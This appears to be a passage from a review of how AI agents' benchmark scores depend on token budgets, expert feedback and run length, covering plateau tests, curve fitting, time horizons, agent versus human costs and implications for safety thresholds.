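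*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) offers a possible cause in small models, which tend to copy text already in their context. After a failed tool call and its error message entered the context, the models wrote exactly the same call again on 19% of items, though they had never written it before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the failed call, whatever the error message said. A scaffold could delete failed calls, but the agent would then lose the evidence of what not to try.

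More detailed feedback isn't always better. On planning puzzles in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking did best, with a 68% success rate, when it got detailed feedback and one style of prompt. With another style, its success rate fell steadily as the feedback became more informative.

Real experts also sometimes reject correct answers, but Jiang and colleagues gave feedback only on wrong ones. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a chemistry model told that its answer was wrong dropped 22–32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. Suppose that an expert rejects every wrong answer and some correct ones, and that the model fixes 6% of the wrong answers and drops 27% of the correct ones the expert rejects. The more accurate the model's first answers are, the more reliable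 the expert has to be. The feedback does more harm than good once the expert rejects a third of the correct answers if 40% of the first answers are right, or about 6% of them if 80% are right.

### Starting from an expert's idea

An expert can also shape the search before it begins. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a multi-agent system from Google that proposes scientific hypotheses. One agent writes hypotheses, and another reviews them and searches the literature to see whether they are new. A third runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs and picks the better one, using a simulated debate for the leading candidates. The results determine each hypothesis's Elo rating, which starts at 1,200. Another agent combines and refines the leaders into new hypotheses, which also enter the tournament. The system also collects the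 most common criticisms and adds them to the agents' instructions.

The researchers divided runs on 203 research goals into ten equal periods. The top ratings rose from the first period to the last. Because they rated each period's hypotheses separately, the top ratings could have fallen, unlike a best-so-far score.

Seven biomedical experts set 15 difficult problems and gave their own best guess for each. When Co-Scientist started from these guesses, the ratings of the resulting ideas at first rose about as fast as those of ideas it developed on its own, then overtook them as it used more compute. Gottweis and colleagues call this result preliminary. To show that the expertise made the difference, they would also have to start the system from other ideas, such as another model's best guess.

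Co-Scientist assigns all these ratings itself. Its agents revise hypotheses in response to criticism from the tournament that rates them, so a rating may rise because the science improved or only because the hypothesis better matches what the judge tends to rate highly. The main evidence that the ratings track accuracy comes from GPQA, which has known answers. Higher-rated answers were right more often, and the top-rated answer to each question was right 78.4% of the time. This is encouraging, but predicting which untested hypothesis will hold up is a different task from recognising a correct exam answer.

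Human judgement gives weaker support. On 11 of the problems, the experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would average 2.5.

Laboratory tests are a stricter check. In three projects, experts chose candidates from Co-Scientist's proposals and tested them on cells or lab-grown tissue.

| Project | Candidates the experts chose | Effective in the laboratory |
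|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for a type of leukaemia | 5, from the top 30 | 3 |
| The same, with no earlier evidence for the drug | 3 | 1 |
| Treatment targets for liver fibrosis | 3 | 2 |

The one success in the second row, KIRA6, was 18 times as potent against one line of leukaemia cells as against non-cancerous cells. Against two other leukaemia lines, it was only about a fifth and a tenth as potent as against the non-cancerous cells, so it is far from a general treatment for leukaemia.

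In another project, Co-Scientist took two days to explain how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its top-ranked explanation matched one the researchers had already found by experiment but not yet published. The researchers therefore knew that the question had an answer, which scientists usually don't know in advance.

### Language models in the expert's place

Experts are expensive, so researchers often use a stronger language model in their place. In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this for most of their tests of HILA, a system in which three agents work on a problem over several rounds. In each round, an agent can endorse another agent's answer, write a new one, or ask the expert and adopt the expert's solution. Training penalises requests for help, so the agents learn to ask selectively.

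Agents scored higher when a stronger model stood in for the human expert. On AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, small Llama agents scored 17.5% with GPT-3.5 as the expert, 33.3% with GPT-4o-mini and 36.7% with GPT-4o. Accuracy also rose with more rounds, from 18.3% with one to 40.8% with four, but fell to 35.0% with five.

Yang and colleagues also replaced the stand-in with 20 PhD students, who answered the questions in advance. The system gave their solutions to agents that asked for help. The next table compares each expert working alone with the agents using that expert's solutions. Without help, the Llama model scored 16.7% on AMC and 57.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

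| Expert | AMC, expert alone | AMC, agents with expert | MMLU, expert alone | MMLU, agents with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 17.5% | 20.8% | 58.0% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.2% | 29.2% | 86.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 46.7% | 33.3% | 87.3% | 67.3% |
| PhD students | 97.5% | 61.7% | 88.0% | 75.3% |

The agents scored highest with help from the human experts, but every expert except GPT-3.5 scored higher alone than the agents did with its help. This was partly because the agents didn't always ask for help, and partly because they made poor use of the help they got. When the researchers gave them a student's complete solution at the start and let them ask GPT-4o for help later, they reached only 65.8% on AMC. When the student gave them only a short idea, they scored less than a point higher on AMC than with GPT-4o's help alone, but 12 points higher on MMLU.

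A stand-in model replies at once, costs little and answers the question it is given, so experiments that use one can't show how agents cope with an expert who replies the next day or thinks the question itself is wrong. The PhD students' answers don't show this either, because the students wrote them before the agents started and couldn't respond to the agents' mistakes.

### Who earned the score?

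When an expert guides an agent, the score measures what the two achieve together. On AMC, help from the PhD students raised the Llama agents' score to 61.7%, from 16.7% for the model alone, but the students alone scored 97.5%. An evaluator needs all three figures to tell whether the agent added anything to what the expert could do alone.

Experts also contribute when they choose which of an agent's proposals to test. Oncologists picked five of Co-Scientist's top 30 leukaemia drugs, and three worked. If 18 of the 30 would have worked, picking five at random would give the same result on average. If only six would have worked, a random pick of five would yield one success on average, and most of the credit would belong to the oncologists. Testing a few of the drugs they rejected would help show which case is closer to the truth.

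The cost of expert feedback includes the expert's time as well as the tokens. For the leukaemia project, an expert spent less than an hour writing the instructions and about three hours reviewing the results. The scientists involved say the system did work that would otherwise take days or weeks. At an illustrative $100 an hour, four hours would cost $400, more than twice the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest network. Player feedback on the games cost less because playtesters spent a total of about 20 minutes playing each version, plus the time to write comments.

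A fair test would compare experts using the agent with a second group working the same number of hours without it, and with the agent running alone on the same compute. An evaluator comparing several agents could give them all the same guidance, written in advance, as Yang and colleagues did. But the expert then can't diagnose an agent's particular mistakes, so the test leaves out one of the main reasons to involve an expert.

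## Do the gains level off?

Longer runs, more attempts, more agents and better feedback all raise scores over some range. If scores have stopped rising by the end of a test, the final score is close to the most the agent can reach with that setup; otherwise, it is only a lower bound. Evaluators' limited budgets can make it hard to tell a plateau from a slow rise.

### Two tests for a plateau

McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the token budget. They turn the gain over that doubling into a slope:

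slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2).

The slope is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a curve counts as flat if its slope is below 1. The second half of the budget doubles the tokens used, and log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, so a flat curve gains less than about 0.3 points in that half. An agent that scores 60.0% at 5 million tokens and 60.2% at 10 million has a slope of about 0.7, so it has levelled off by this rule.

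The researchers call the rule a descriptive convention, and it does not account for chance. On TerminalBench, each model made 430 runs in each feedback condition. If one of those runs first succeeds in the second half of its budget, the slope is 0.8, which counts as a plateau. If two do, the slope is 1.5, which counts as a rising curve. On FrontierMath, with only 60 runs per condition, a single late success gives a slope of 5.5.

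Li and colleagues do allow for chance. Their test compares each task at one limit on the length of the record with the same task at the next limit up. If each task runs once per limit, a newly solved task counts as +1, a newly failed one as −1 and an unchanged one as 0. The average, d, is the estimated gain. The researchers resample the tasks 10,000 times to estimate σ, the amount by which d varies by chance, and calculate

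C = d − 1.645 × σ × √((N − n)/(N − 1)),

where n is the number of tasks tested and N is the number they were drawn from. The gain is statistically significant if C is above zero. The plateau begins at the highest limit that still brought a significant gain.

For Qwen3-235B on 189 search tasks, C fell to −0.045 at the step from 112,000 to 128,000 tokens, so the plateau begins at 112,000. A negative C means the data can't rule out a loss, but they may be equally compatible with a small gain, so it doesn't show that the gain was zero.

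If one task in five changes its result between two token limits, a gain measured on 189 tasks must exceed about 5 points to be statistically significant. The step from 112,000 to 128,000 tokens lengthens the record by 14%, so an agent that gains 10 points per tenfold increase would gain 0.6 points. The paired test would miss that gain more than nine times in ten, and the result would be read as a plateau, even though a slope of 10 counts as clearly rising under McFadyen and colleagues' rule. Reporting the slope with a confidence interval would avoid both problems by showing how much further growth is consistent with the data.

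### Where the curves flattened

McFadyen and colleagues applied their rule to the five benchmarks in their main experiment and to two sets of hacking results that AISI had collected earlier.

| Benchmark | Token limit | Models still rising at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | None of 6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 1 of 6 without feedback, 2 of 6 with oracle feedback |
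| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | Some, with no clear pattern |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | Mostly the newer models |
| The Last Ones (one long network attack) | 100 million | 3 of 5 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 6 of 6 |
| Short hacking tasks | 50 million | 10 of 10 |

All six models' scores levelled off on HealthBench within its usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench and the short hacking tasks, even the highest limits were too low to show where scores would level off.

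Two models' scores levelled off on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, seems to have reached a point in the attack that it couldn't get past. The score of Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, probably levelled off because the model was already completing most of the steps. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than the rest.

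The results are harder to interpret on SWE-Bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5's score was still rising only without feedback and Claude Opus 4.6's only with it. This difference may be due to chance, since two late successes in 500 runs are enough to change whether a model's score counts as still rising.

A score that plateaus within one run can still rise with several runs. HealthBench plateaued earliest of the seven but gained the most when the researchers split the budget among ten runs.

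### Limits that look like plateaus

A curve can also flatten because the agent can't use its whole budget. If a scaffold allows 50 turns and each turn takes about 20,000 tokens, the agent stops at around a million tokens. Its scores with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 million tokens will be about the same, even if more turns would have raised them.

Such limits are common. Published evaluations of SWE-Bench Pro stop agents after 50 to 250 turns. TerminalBench sets a time limit for each task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. Readers often can't check for this problem, because 93% of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed don't state a turn limit and 77% don't state a time limit.

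The paper's scaffold has a rule that ends runs when agents repeat answers, which also flattens the average because a run's score stays fixed once it ends. On SWE-Bench Pro with oracle feedback, almost no runs used up their tokens, so a larger token budget could barely raise the score. A scaffold that prompted stuck agents to try something new might still raise it a good deal.

Technical faults can have the same effect in very long runs. In ByteDance's *EdgeBench*, GPT-5.4 suffered many more service interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour, and its later scores moved away from the forecast based on its earlier ones. *EdgeBench* argues that a benchmark of day-long work should include interruptions because real users face them. Including them is reasonable for a customer choosing a service, but it makes the curve a poorer guide to the model's limits.

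### The log-sigmoid curve

*EdgeBench* makes the strongest claim about the shape of these curves. Five models made three 12-hour runs at each of its 134 tasks, and the researchers averaged the best score so far over all the tasks. The averages closely follow a log-sigmoid curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β).

Here t is the time the agent has worked, and S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches. The agent reaches half of that ceiling at time t_mid. A larger β means most of the rise happens over a narrower range of times.

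The curve comes from a simple picture of how agents make progress, in which a task consists of many small units of score and each unit an agent has unlocked can help it unlock others. For example, an agent writing software needs a program that runs before it can find most of the bugs, and in mathematics a proved lemma makes the next proof easier.

If x is the share of attainable units that the agent has unlocked, the theory gives

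dx / d(log t) = β × x × (1 − x).

Progress is slow at first because x is small and the agent has little to build on. It is fastest when x is one half, then slows as 1 − x, the share still locked, approaches zero.

Time enters as a logarithm because the theory assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the necessary search by the same factor. If that factor is 3 and the first level takes an hour, the next levels take 3, 9 and 27 hours. Solving the equation gives

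x / (1 − x) = (t / t_mid)^β,

which is the log-sigmoid curve in another form. If β is 1, every doubling of the time doubles the ratio of what the agent has gained to what remains.

The curve accounts for at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average score over 12 hours (R² ≥ 0.997). It also fits longer runs on fewer tasks (R² ≥ 0.993), in which four models ran for 28 hours on 80 tasks and two models ran for 72 hours on 18 tasks.

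These numbers are less impressive than they look. An average of best-so-far scores over many tasks is smooth and can't fall, so many simple curves fit it well. Even a straight line against the logarithm of time fits the six scores that *EdgeBench* lists for Claude Opus 4.8, from 2 to 12 hours, with an R² of 0.97.

The close fit also isn't evidence for the theory, because other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. The typical error was 0.390 points for the log-sigmoid and at most 0.404 for the three other curves the researchers tried. One of those, the log-probit curve, had an error of 0.398, though it describes units that each have a fixed difficulty and don't help unlock one another. The researchers acknowledge that the fit doesn't show which curve is right, and they choose the log-sigmoid on theoretical grounds. Their restart experiment, in which continuous runs beat repeated fresh starts,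 is better evidence that earlier progress helps later progress.

The curve describes averages across tasks, so a user can't rely on it to predict when an agent will finish a particular job. The score in a single run may stay flat for hours and then jump, and the fit improves steadily as the researchers average over more tasks. The theory also requires the tasks to have similar midpoints and speeds, and it can fail if one hard step blocks everything after it.

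### What the curve can predict

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after 2 hours, 48.1 after 6 and 51.3 after 12. The forecasts below are illustrative calculations from those three scores and don't come from *EdgeBench*. Only one log-sigmoid curve passes through all three points. It has a ceiling of 55.4, a midpoint of 0.79 hours and a β of 0.93. At 4, 8 and 10 hours, it is within about 0.3 points of the published scores. Its forecast for 24 hours is

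55.4 / (1 + (0.79/24)^0.93) = 53.2.

A straight line in log time through the last two data points has no ceiling. The score rose by 3.2 points between 6 and 12 hours, so the line predicts another 3.2-point rise by 24 hours, to 54.5. The next table adds the three S-curves, each drawn through the same three data points.

| Curve | Ceiling | Forecast for 24 hours | Forecast for 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
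| Weibull | 53.0 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Log-probit | 54.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 |
| Log-sigmoid | 55.4 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Log-Gompertz | 56.1 | 53.3 | 54.9 |
| Straight line in log time | None | 54.5 | 59.6 |

At 24 hours, twice the tested time, the forecasts from the log-sigmoid and from a straight line that never levels off differ by only 1.3 points. A small error in the data could hide that difference. The log-sigmoid would predict 53.8 at 24 hours if the true 12-hour score were 0.3 points higher, and the straight line would predict 53.9 if it were 0.3 points lower. The two forecasts don't differ by 5 points until 72 hours.

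The ceiling is even less certain than the forecasts. GPT-5.5 scored 36.8, 44.5 and 48.4 at those times, and the same calculation gives it a ceiling of about 60. That is higher than Claude Opus 4.8's ceiling, although GPT-5.5 scored lower at every published checkpoint. Changing GPT-5.5's 12-hour score by 0.3 points in either direction moves its estimated ceiling to about 57 or 65. Fitting the whole curve would make the estimate less sensitive to such changes, but any ceiling above the highest measured score depends on which type of curve is fitted.

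*EdgeBench* also fits its curve to only the first 6.5 hours of the 12-hour run and predicts the rest, with a typical error below 1 point for every model. But this is an easy test of the curve. For Claude Opus 4.8, a straight line through the scores at 4 and 6 hours, with time on a log scale, also has a typical error below 1 point. It predicts 49.8, 51.1 and 52.2 at 8, 10 and 12 hours, and the actual scores were 49.8, 50.9 and 51.3.

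The fits that include the 28-hour and 72-hour runs give better evidence that the gains slow. Across all the time windows combined, the straight line's typical error was 0.717 points, nearly twice that of the S-curves. This is good evidence of a slowdown relative to a straight line, but not of how high the ceiling is. The researchers warn that S_max applies to the range of times they fitted and isn't an absolute limit. With much more time, an agent may find routes to score units that were previously out of reach.

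### Agents and people over longer times

When an agent's score levels off, comparing it with human scores can show whether the agent has reached the limit of the task or only its own limit. One contest that allows this comparison is RectJoin, which AtCoder held over two weeks in 2022. Contestants wrote programs that earn points by drawing rectangles on a grid of dots, and they could keep submitting improved versions. Nobody knows the best possible score. Modern coding agents were not yet widely available, so the contestants worked without their help.

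Researchers later recreated the contest for two agents, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Each agent made five 24-hour runs of up to 100 million tokens each. The agents could submit programs and see their scores throughout, and if one stopped early, the researchers resumed the same session. The researchers compared the agents' best scores so far with those of the top 10 and top 50 contestants, and converted the win rates into Elo ratings.

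The agents improved quickly for a few hours, but their scores had flattened by the end of the day. The contestants started more slowly but kept improving for days, and eventually led by a wide margin. By 24 hours, the agents were gaining less than the repeated-sampling line predicts for fresh attempts, while the contestants gained more over longer periods. The agents plateaued with room left to improve, since people reached much better scores on the same task.

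The comparison favours the contestants in one respect: the researchers counted every agent run but chose both groups of contestants from the final standings, which selects people who were still improving late in the contest. A typical contestant may have levelled off much earlier. The comparison also covers only one task. The agents had one day rather than two weeks, so they might have made another advance later.

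METR had found a similar pattern in 2024 on the machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench. With a total of 2 hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With 8 hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. But the 32 hours were a total across several attempts, so that result doesn't show one person improving for 32 hours.

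Newer evidence is mixed. Anthropic's agents did much better than two researchers at training strong models with weak labels, though the agents could check their results against the test data without limit. Agents can now make progress for much longer than a day on some tasks, such as AISI's hardest network and the largest MirrorCode programs. Giving such agents the full two weeks on RectJoin would show whether their progress still levels off after a day.

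### New models move the ceiling

A plateau is specific to one model, and the next model often passes it. On *EdgeBench*, GPT-5.4 gained 2.8 points when its time doubled from 6 to 12 hours, finishing at 39.3. GPT-5.5, released seven weeks later, reached 42.1 after 4 hours and finished at 48.4. Interruptions to GPT-5.4's runs may explain some of the difference.

To measure how quickly models improve during a run, the researchers selected 18 tasks on which different models' first attempts score about the same, 6.9 on average. They defined learning speed as the number of points an agent gains in the next two hours of work. The similar starting scores reduce the advantage of models that know more at the outset.

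Learning speed rose roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It doubled about every three months, based on a trend line through the two leading models at each release date. Later models generally improved their best score with a larger share of their submissions. More frequent submissions don't explain the rise, because newer GPT models submitted more often but newer models from other companies did not.

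This trend can't continue for long on the same tasks. An agent that starts at 7 on a 100-point scale can gain at most 93 points. If it gains 25 points in two hours, its learning speed can double once, to 50 points in two hours, but a second doubling would require a gain of 100. Researchers would then need harder tasks or shorter time limits to keep measuring the trend.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models also reach higher scores at the largest budgets. They measured this with a rank correlation between release date and score, which is 1 if every newer model scores higher than every older one.

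| Benchmark | Correlation with score at the largest budget | Correlation with slope after the first successes |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| TerminalBench | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| FrontierMath | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| HealthBench | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Newer models also tended to start solving tasks at smaller budgets. In the first three rows, their scores then rose faster with each tenfold increase in tokens, so a larger budget would widen their lead over older models. On HealthBench, neither a newer model nor a larger budget made much difference. The grader or the scaffold may limit that score, and McFadyen and colleagues don't rule out either. Most of these correlations cover only six models, so their general direction is more reliable than their exact strength.

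### Scales with and without an upper limit

Some curves flatten because the score has an upper limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) starts from the theorem that a score must eventually settle at some value if it never falls and has an upper limit. A percentage score therefore has to level off even if the underlying ability keeps growing.

Suppose a task consists of many independent steps and a single mistake ruins it. If the agent has probability ε of making a mistake at each step, it completes an n-step task with probability (1 − ε)^n. The longest task it completes at least half the time has about 0.69/ε steps.

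| Chance of a mistake per step | Steps done correctly | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 7 steps |
| 1% | 99% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 693 steps |

The second and third columns describe the same agent, but the second seems to level off, with a gain of 9 points followed by 0.9, while the third grows tenfold each time. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice between these measures with two software engineers. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right at each check, so improvements matter less and less to this engineer as accuracy nears 100%. The other wants the agent to complete the longest possible task with a tolerable error rate, and continues to benefit as accuracy improves.

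Win rates and Elo differ in the same way. A win rate can't exceed 100%, but an Elo rating has no built-in maximum.

The maximum possible score of 100% doesn't explain every plateau, however. Claude Opus 4.8's fitted ceiling on EdgeBench is about 55. If its score instead kept rising by 3.2 points with each doubling of time, it would take about 52 years to reach 100. We therefore can't infer from the maximum whether the score will level off in the next few days of work.

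The choice of scale also affects whether well-funded users keep their advantage. Suppose two users run the same model, and one's token budget grows tenfold every year while the other's doubles. If the score has an upper limit, the gap between the users eventually closes, because both scores approach the same value. If the score instead keeps rising by 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, the first user gains 10 points a year, the second gains about 3, and the gap keeps growing. For scores without an upper limit, Fogelson and colleagues show that the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, assuming its growth is reasonably regular.

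Scores can still level off on a scale with no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues cite Jones's 2021 work on board games, in which Elo ratings levelled off as programs used more compute per game. They also cite Ord's finding that METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, shows sharply diminishing returns to test-time compute. In RectJoin, the agents' Elo ratings flattened while the contestants' kept rising, so the scale can't have caused the plateau.

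## What a score means when it depends on the budget

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a set success rate, usually 50% or 80%. This is more practical than a percentage score, which doesn't show how much work a model can take over from a person.

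### Tasks measured in human hours

METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six runs at each task, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s).

Here, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and s sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and s is 1, the model succeeds on 20% of 32-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is only two hours.

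A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average, and the chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

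Time-horizon estimates are rough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 3 hours to over 12. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the others take. It considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results treating human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI, so a tenfold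 increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Two hours or fourteen

AISI uses an 80% horizon to track progress on its short hacking tasks. It normally allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that a constant limit makes models comparable over time, and that without the limit the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

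When AISI later estimated time horizons with 50 million tokens, the estimate for the best current models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper.

The trend steepens because newer models gain more from a larger budget. Suppose the best model a year ago had a horizon of 15 minutes with the small budget and 30 minutes with the large one. With the small budget, the horizon would have doubled three times in a year to reach 2 hours, or once every four months. With the large budget, it would have doubled 4.8 times to reach 14 hours, or once every two and a half months. An evaluator who tested only at 2.5 million tokens would underestimate both the newest model and the speed of progress.

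The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. When AISI described the tasks, the longest took a human 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. But AISI also has direct evidence that scores under the token limit understate ability. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. When AISI removed the limit, it solved the sixth every time too.

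Raising the token budget twentyfold lengthened the models' horizon about sevenfold. AISI's relation between human time and the fewest tokens used in a successful run implies that the horizon would have lengthened at least twentyfold if tokens were the only limit. The models' ability must therefore also have held them back.

### When a safety test stops too early

Developers and governments use such tests to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Suppose a rule requires stronger safeguards once a model's 80% horizon on hacking tasks reaches eight hours. The best current models would fall below that threshold with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and above it with a limit of 50 million. In AISI's earlier tests, runs with the larger limit cost about $10 on average, which almost any attacker could afford.

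Well-funded attackers could spend far more. In slides for a course at Stanford (2026), Noam Brown of OpenAI writes that safety evaluators typically spend less than $100 on running a model, while a state could easily spend $10 million. At AISI's cost per token, $10 million would buy a million runs of 50 million tokens. Brown therefore wants evaluators to project their results to larger budgets.

Low-budget results matter as well. McFadyen and colleagues point out that they show what people with little money could do, whereas high-budget results show what is possible for well-resourced groups. As prices fall, people with little money also tend to gain the abilities that well-resourced groups already have. Brown suggests that a capability costing $1 million today might later cost $100. If the cost of a given result falls fourfold a year, as Forethought estimates, that drop would take between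 six and seven years.

Larger budgets also complicate laws that set thresholds by the computation used to *train* a model. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that increasing test-time compute tenfold can improve results as much as increasing training compute three- to tenfold. By that estimate, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the threshold, could match one trained with 1.5 to 5 times the threshold if it used ten times as much test-time compute.

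The gains from more test-time compute often level off after a few tenfold increases. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds this in every release period it covers and concludes that test-time compute doesn't completely undermine training compute thresholds. That is reasonable for tasks where scores level off early, but scores on AISI's hacking tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens.

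Test-time compute also changes the risk from stolen models. Ord argues that a thief who wants to serve millions of customers gains less if running the model is the main expense. But a thief who needs only a few answers, such as information for making a weapon, can spend a large budget on them.

### What an agent costs compared with a person

An employer usually cares whether an agent costs more than a human expert, though an attacker may not. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord compared the two costs using a METR chart of time horizons at different levels of spending. He divided the spending by the horizon, measured in the hours a human would need, to get an hourly cost. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour.

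The agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at their cheapest points, and far more near the limit of their abilities. Grok 4's hourly cost rose from $0.40 to $13, and that of OpenAI's o3 from $40 to $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. The cost per task therefore rose from roughly $10 to $240, about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long.

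Ord sees moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially as horizons grow. If so, agents will be able to do a task some time before it is worth paying them to do it. He warns that the chart covers few models and that its prices for OpenAI's newer models may be several times too high, because they were estimates based on the older o1.

His method probably also overstates what a typical task costs. METR's chart shows the spending limit for each task, and a successful run may use much less. Suppose a $200 limit lets a model solve some four-hour tasks, and these successes raise its 50% horizon to 1.5 hours. Dividing $200 by 1.5 gives $133 an hour, although the four-hour tasks cost at most $50 an hour.

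Newer results on long tasks look far cheaper. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt the gotree toolkit for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the same work would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost $9,600 to $81,600 at $120 an hour and 40 hours a week. Even if an engineer needed another day to fix Claude's version, its total cost would be about $1,200. But this is one successful project with good tests. Where attempts often fail, the fair figure is the cost per success plus the cost of identifying the failures.

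For tasks with a numerical score, METR (2026) proposes an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones. METR measured it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work and costs roughly $2,500.

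METR's researchers spent more than $10,000 on agents that started from a record of about 86 seconds, and found horizons between $0 and $3,000. At $2,500 per 1%, a $3,000 horizon corresponds to a 1.2% improvement, or about one second. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress because they had selected lucky timings, but new measurements of their final programs showed none. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

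METR suggests that paying for a second run wouldn't double the gain, because agents find only certain kinds of improvement and would have fewer left to find. The results may also understate what agents can do now. Running experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better scaffold could reduce that. The Decoder notes that METR didn't test newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5.

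### What evaluators should report

AISI and Noam Brown want evaluators to publish a curve of performance against compute instead of a single score. Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, also calls on developers to update their safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. Ord's main request is that METR plot agents' hourly cost against their release dates.

McFadyen and colleagues add that evaluators should state the rules of the test, including those on submissions and feedback, and compare generations of models over the same wide range of budgets. AISI shows separately how many tasks a model can solve at each budget and how reliably it solves them, so that readers can tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or from a test that stopped too soon.

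A single number can still be useful if it fits the decision. A METR (2026) note on measures of ability compares the options, and the table lists five of them.

| Measure | What it reports | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | The score after, say, $100 | The score is still rising at that budget |
| Score at the plateau | The score once more spending adds little | The score never levels off |
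| Cost of a fixed score | The spending needed to reach, say, 60% | The model never reaches that score |
| Expenditure horizon | The budget up to which an agent matches a human | The agent is better at every budget |
| Cost relative to a human | Human cost divided by agent cost for the same result | The ratio depends heavily on the result chosen |

A reader can get any of the first three from a published curve, but no single one is enough to reconstruct the curve. Calculating the last two also requires a curve for people, or at least what people cost.

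"Equal budgets" can mean equal tokens, money or time. Tokens are easy to count, but a token from one model may cost many times as much as a token from another. Money is a more useful measure for a buyer and can include the cost of experiments, but prices change. Reporting both tokens and prices lets readers update the comparison when they do.

A reported score should come with both the budget and whether the agent received feedback. For a user who can't check answers, the relevant curve is the one without feedback, which on Humanity's Last Exam rose only about half as far as the curve with feedback. METR also recommends telling agents their budget and how they will be scored, since someone with a week may plan differently from someone with a day.

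### Paying for longer tests

Long tests are expensive and slow. METR makes about 1,000 runs to estimate one model's horizon, which takes at least one to two weeks. Those runs would cost $10,000 at $10 each, or about $250,000 at the gotree run's cost of $251. Time may be harder to find than money, because a month-long test forces a developer to either delay its release by a month or release the model before the result is known.

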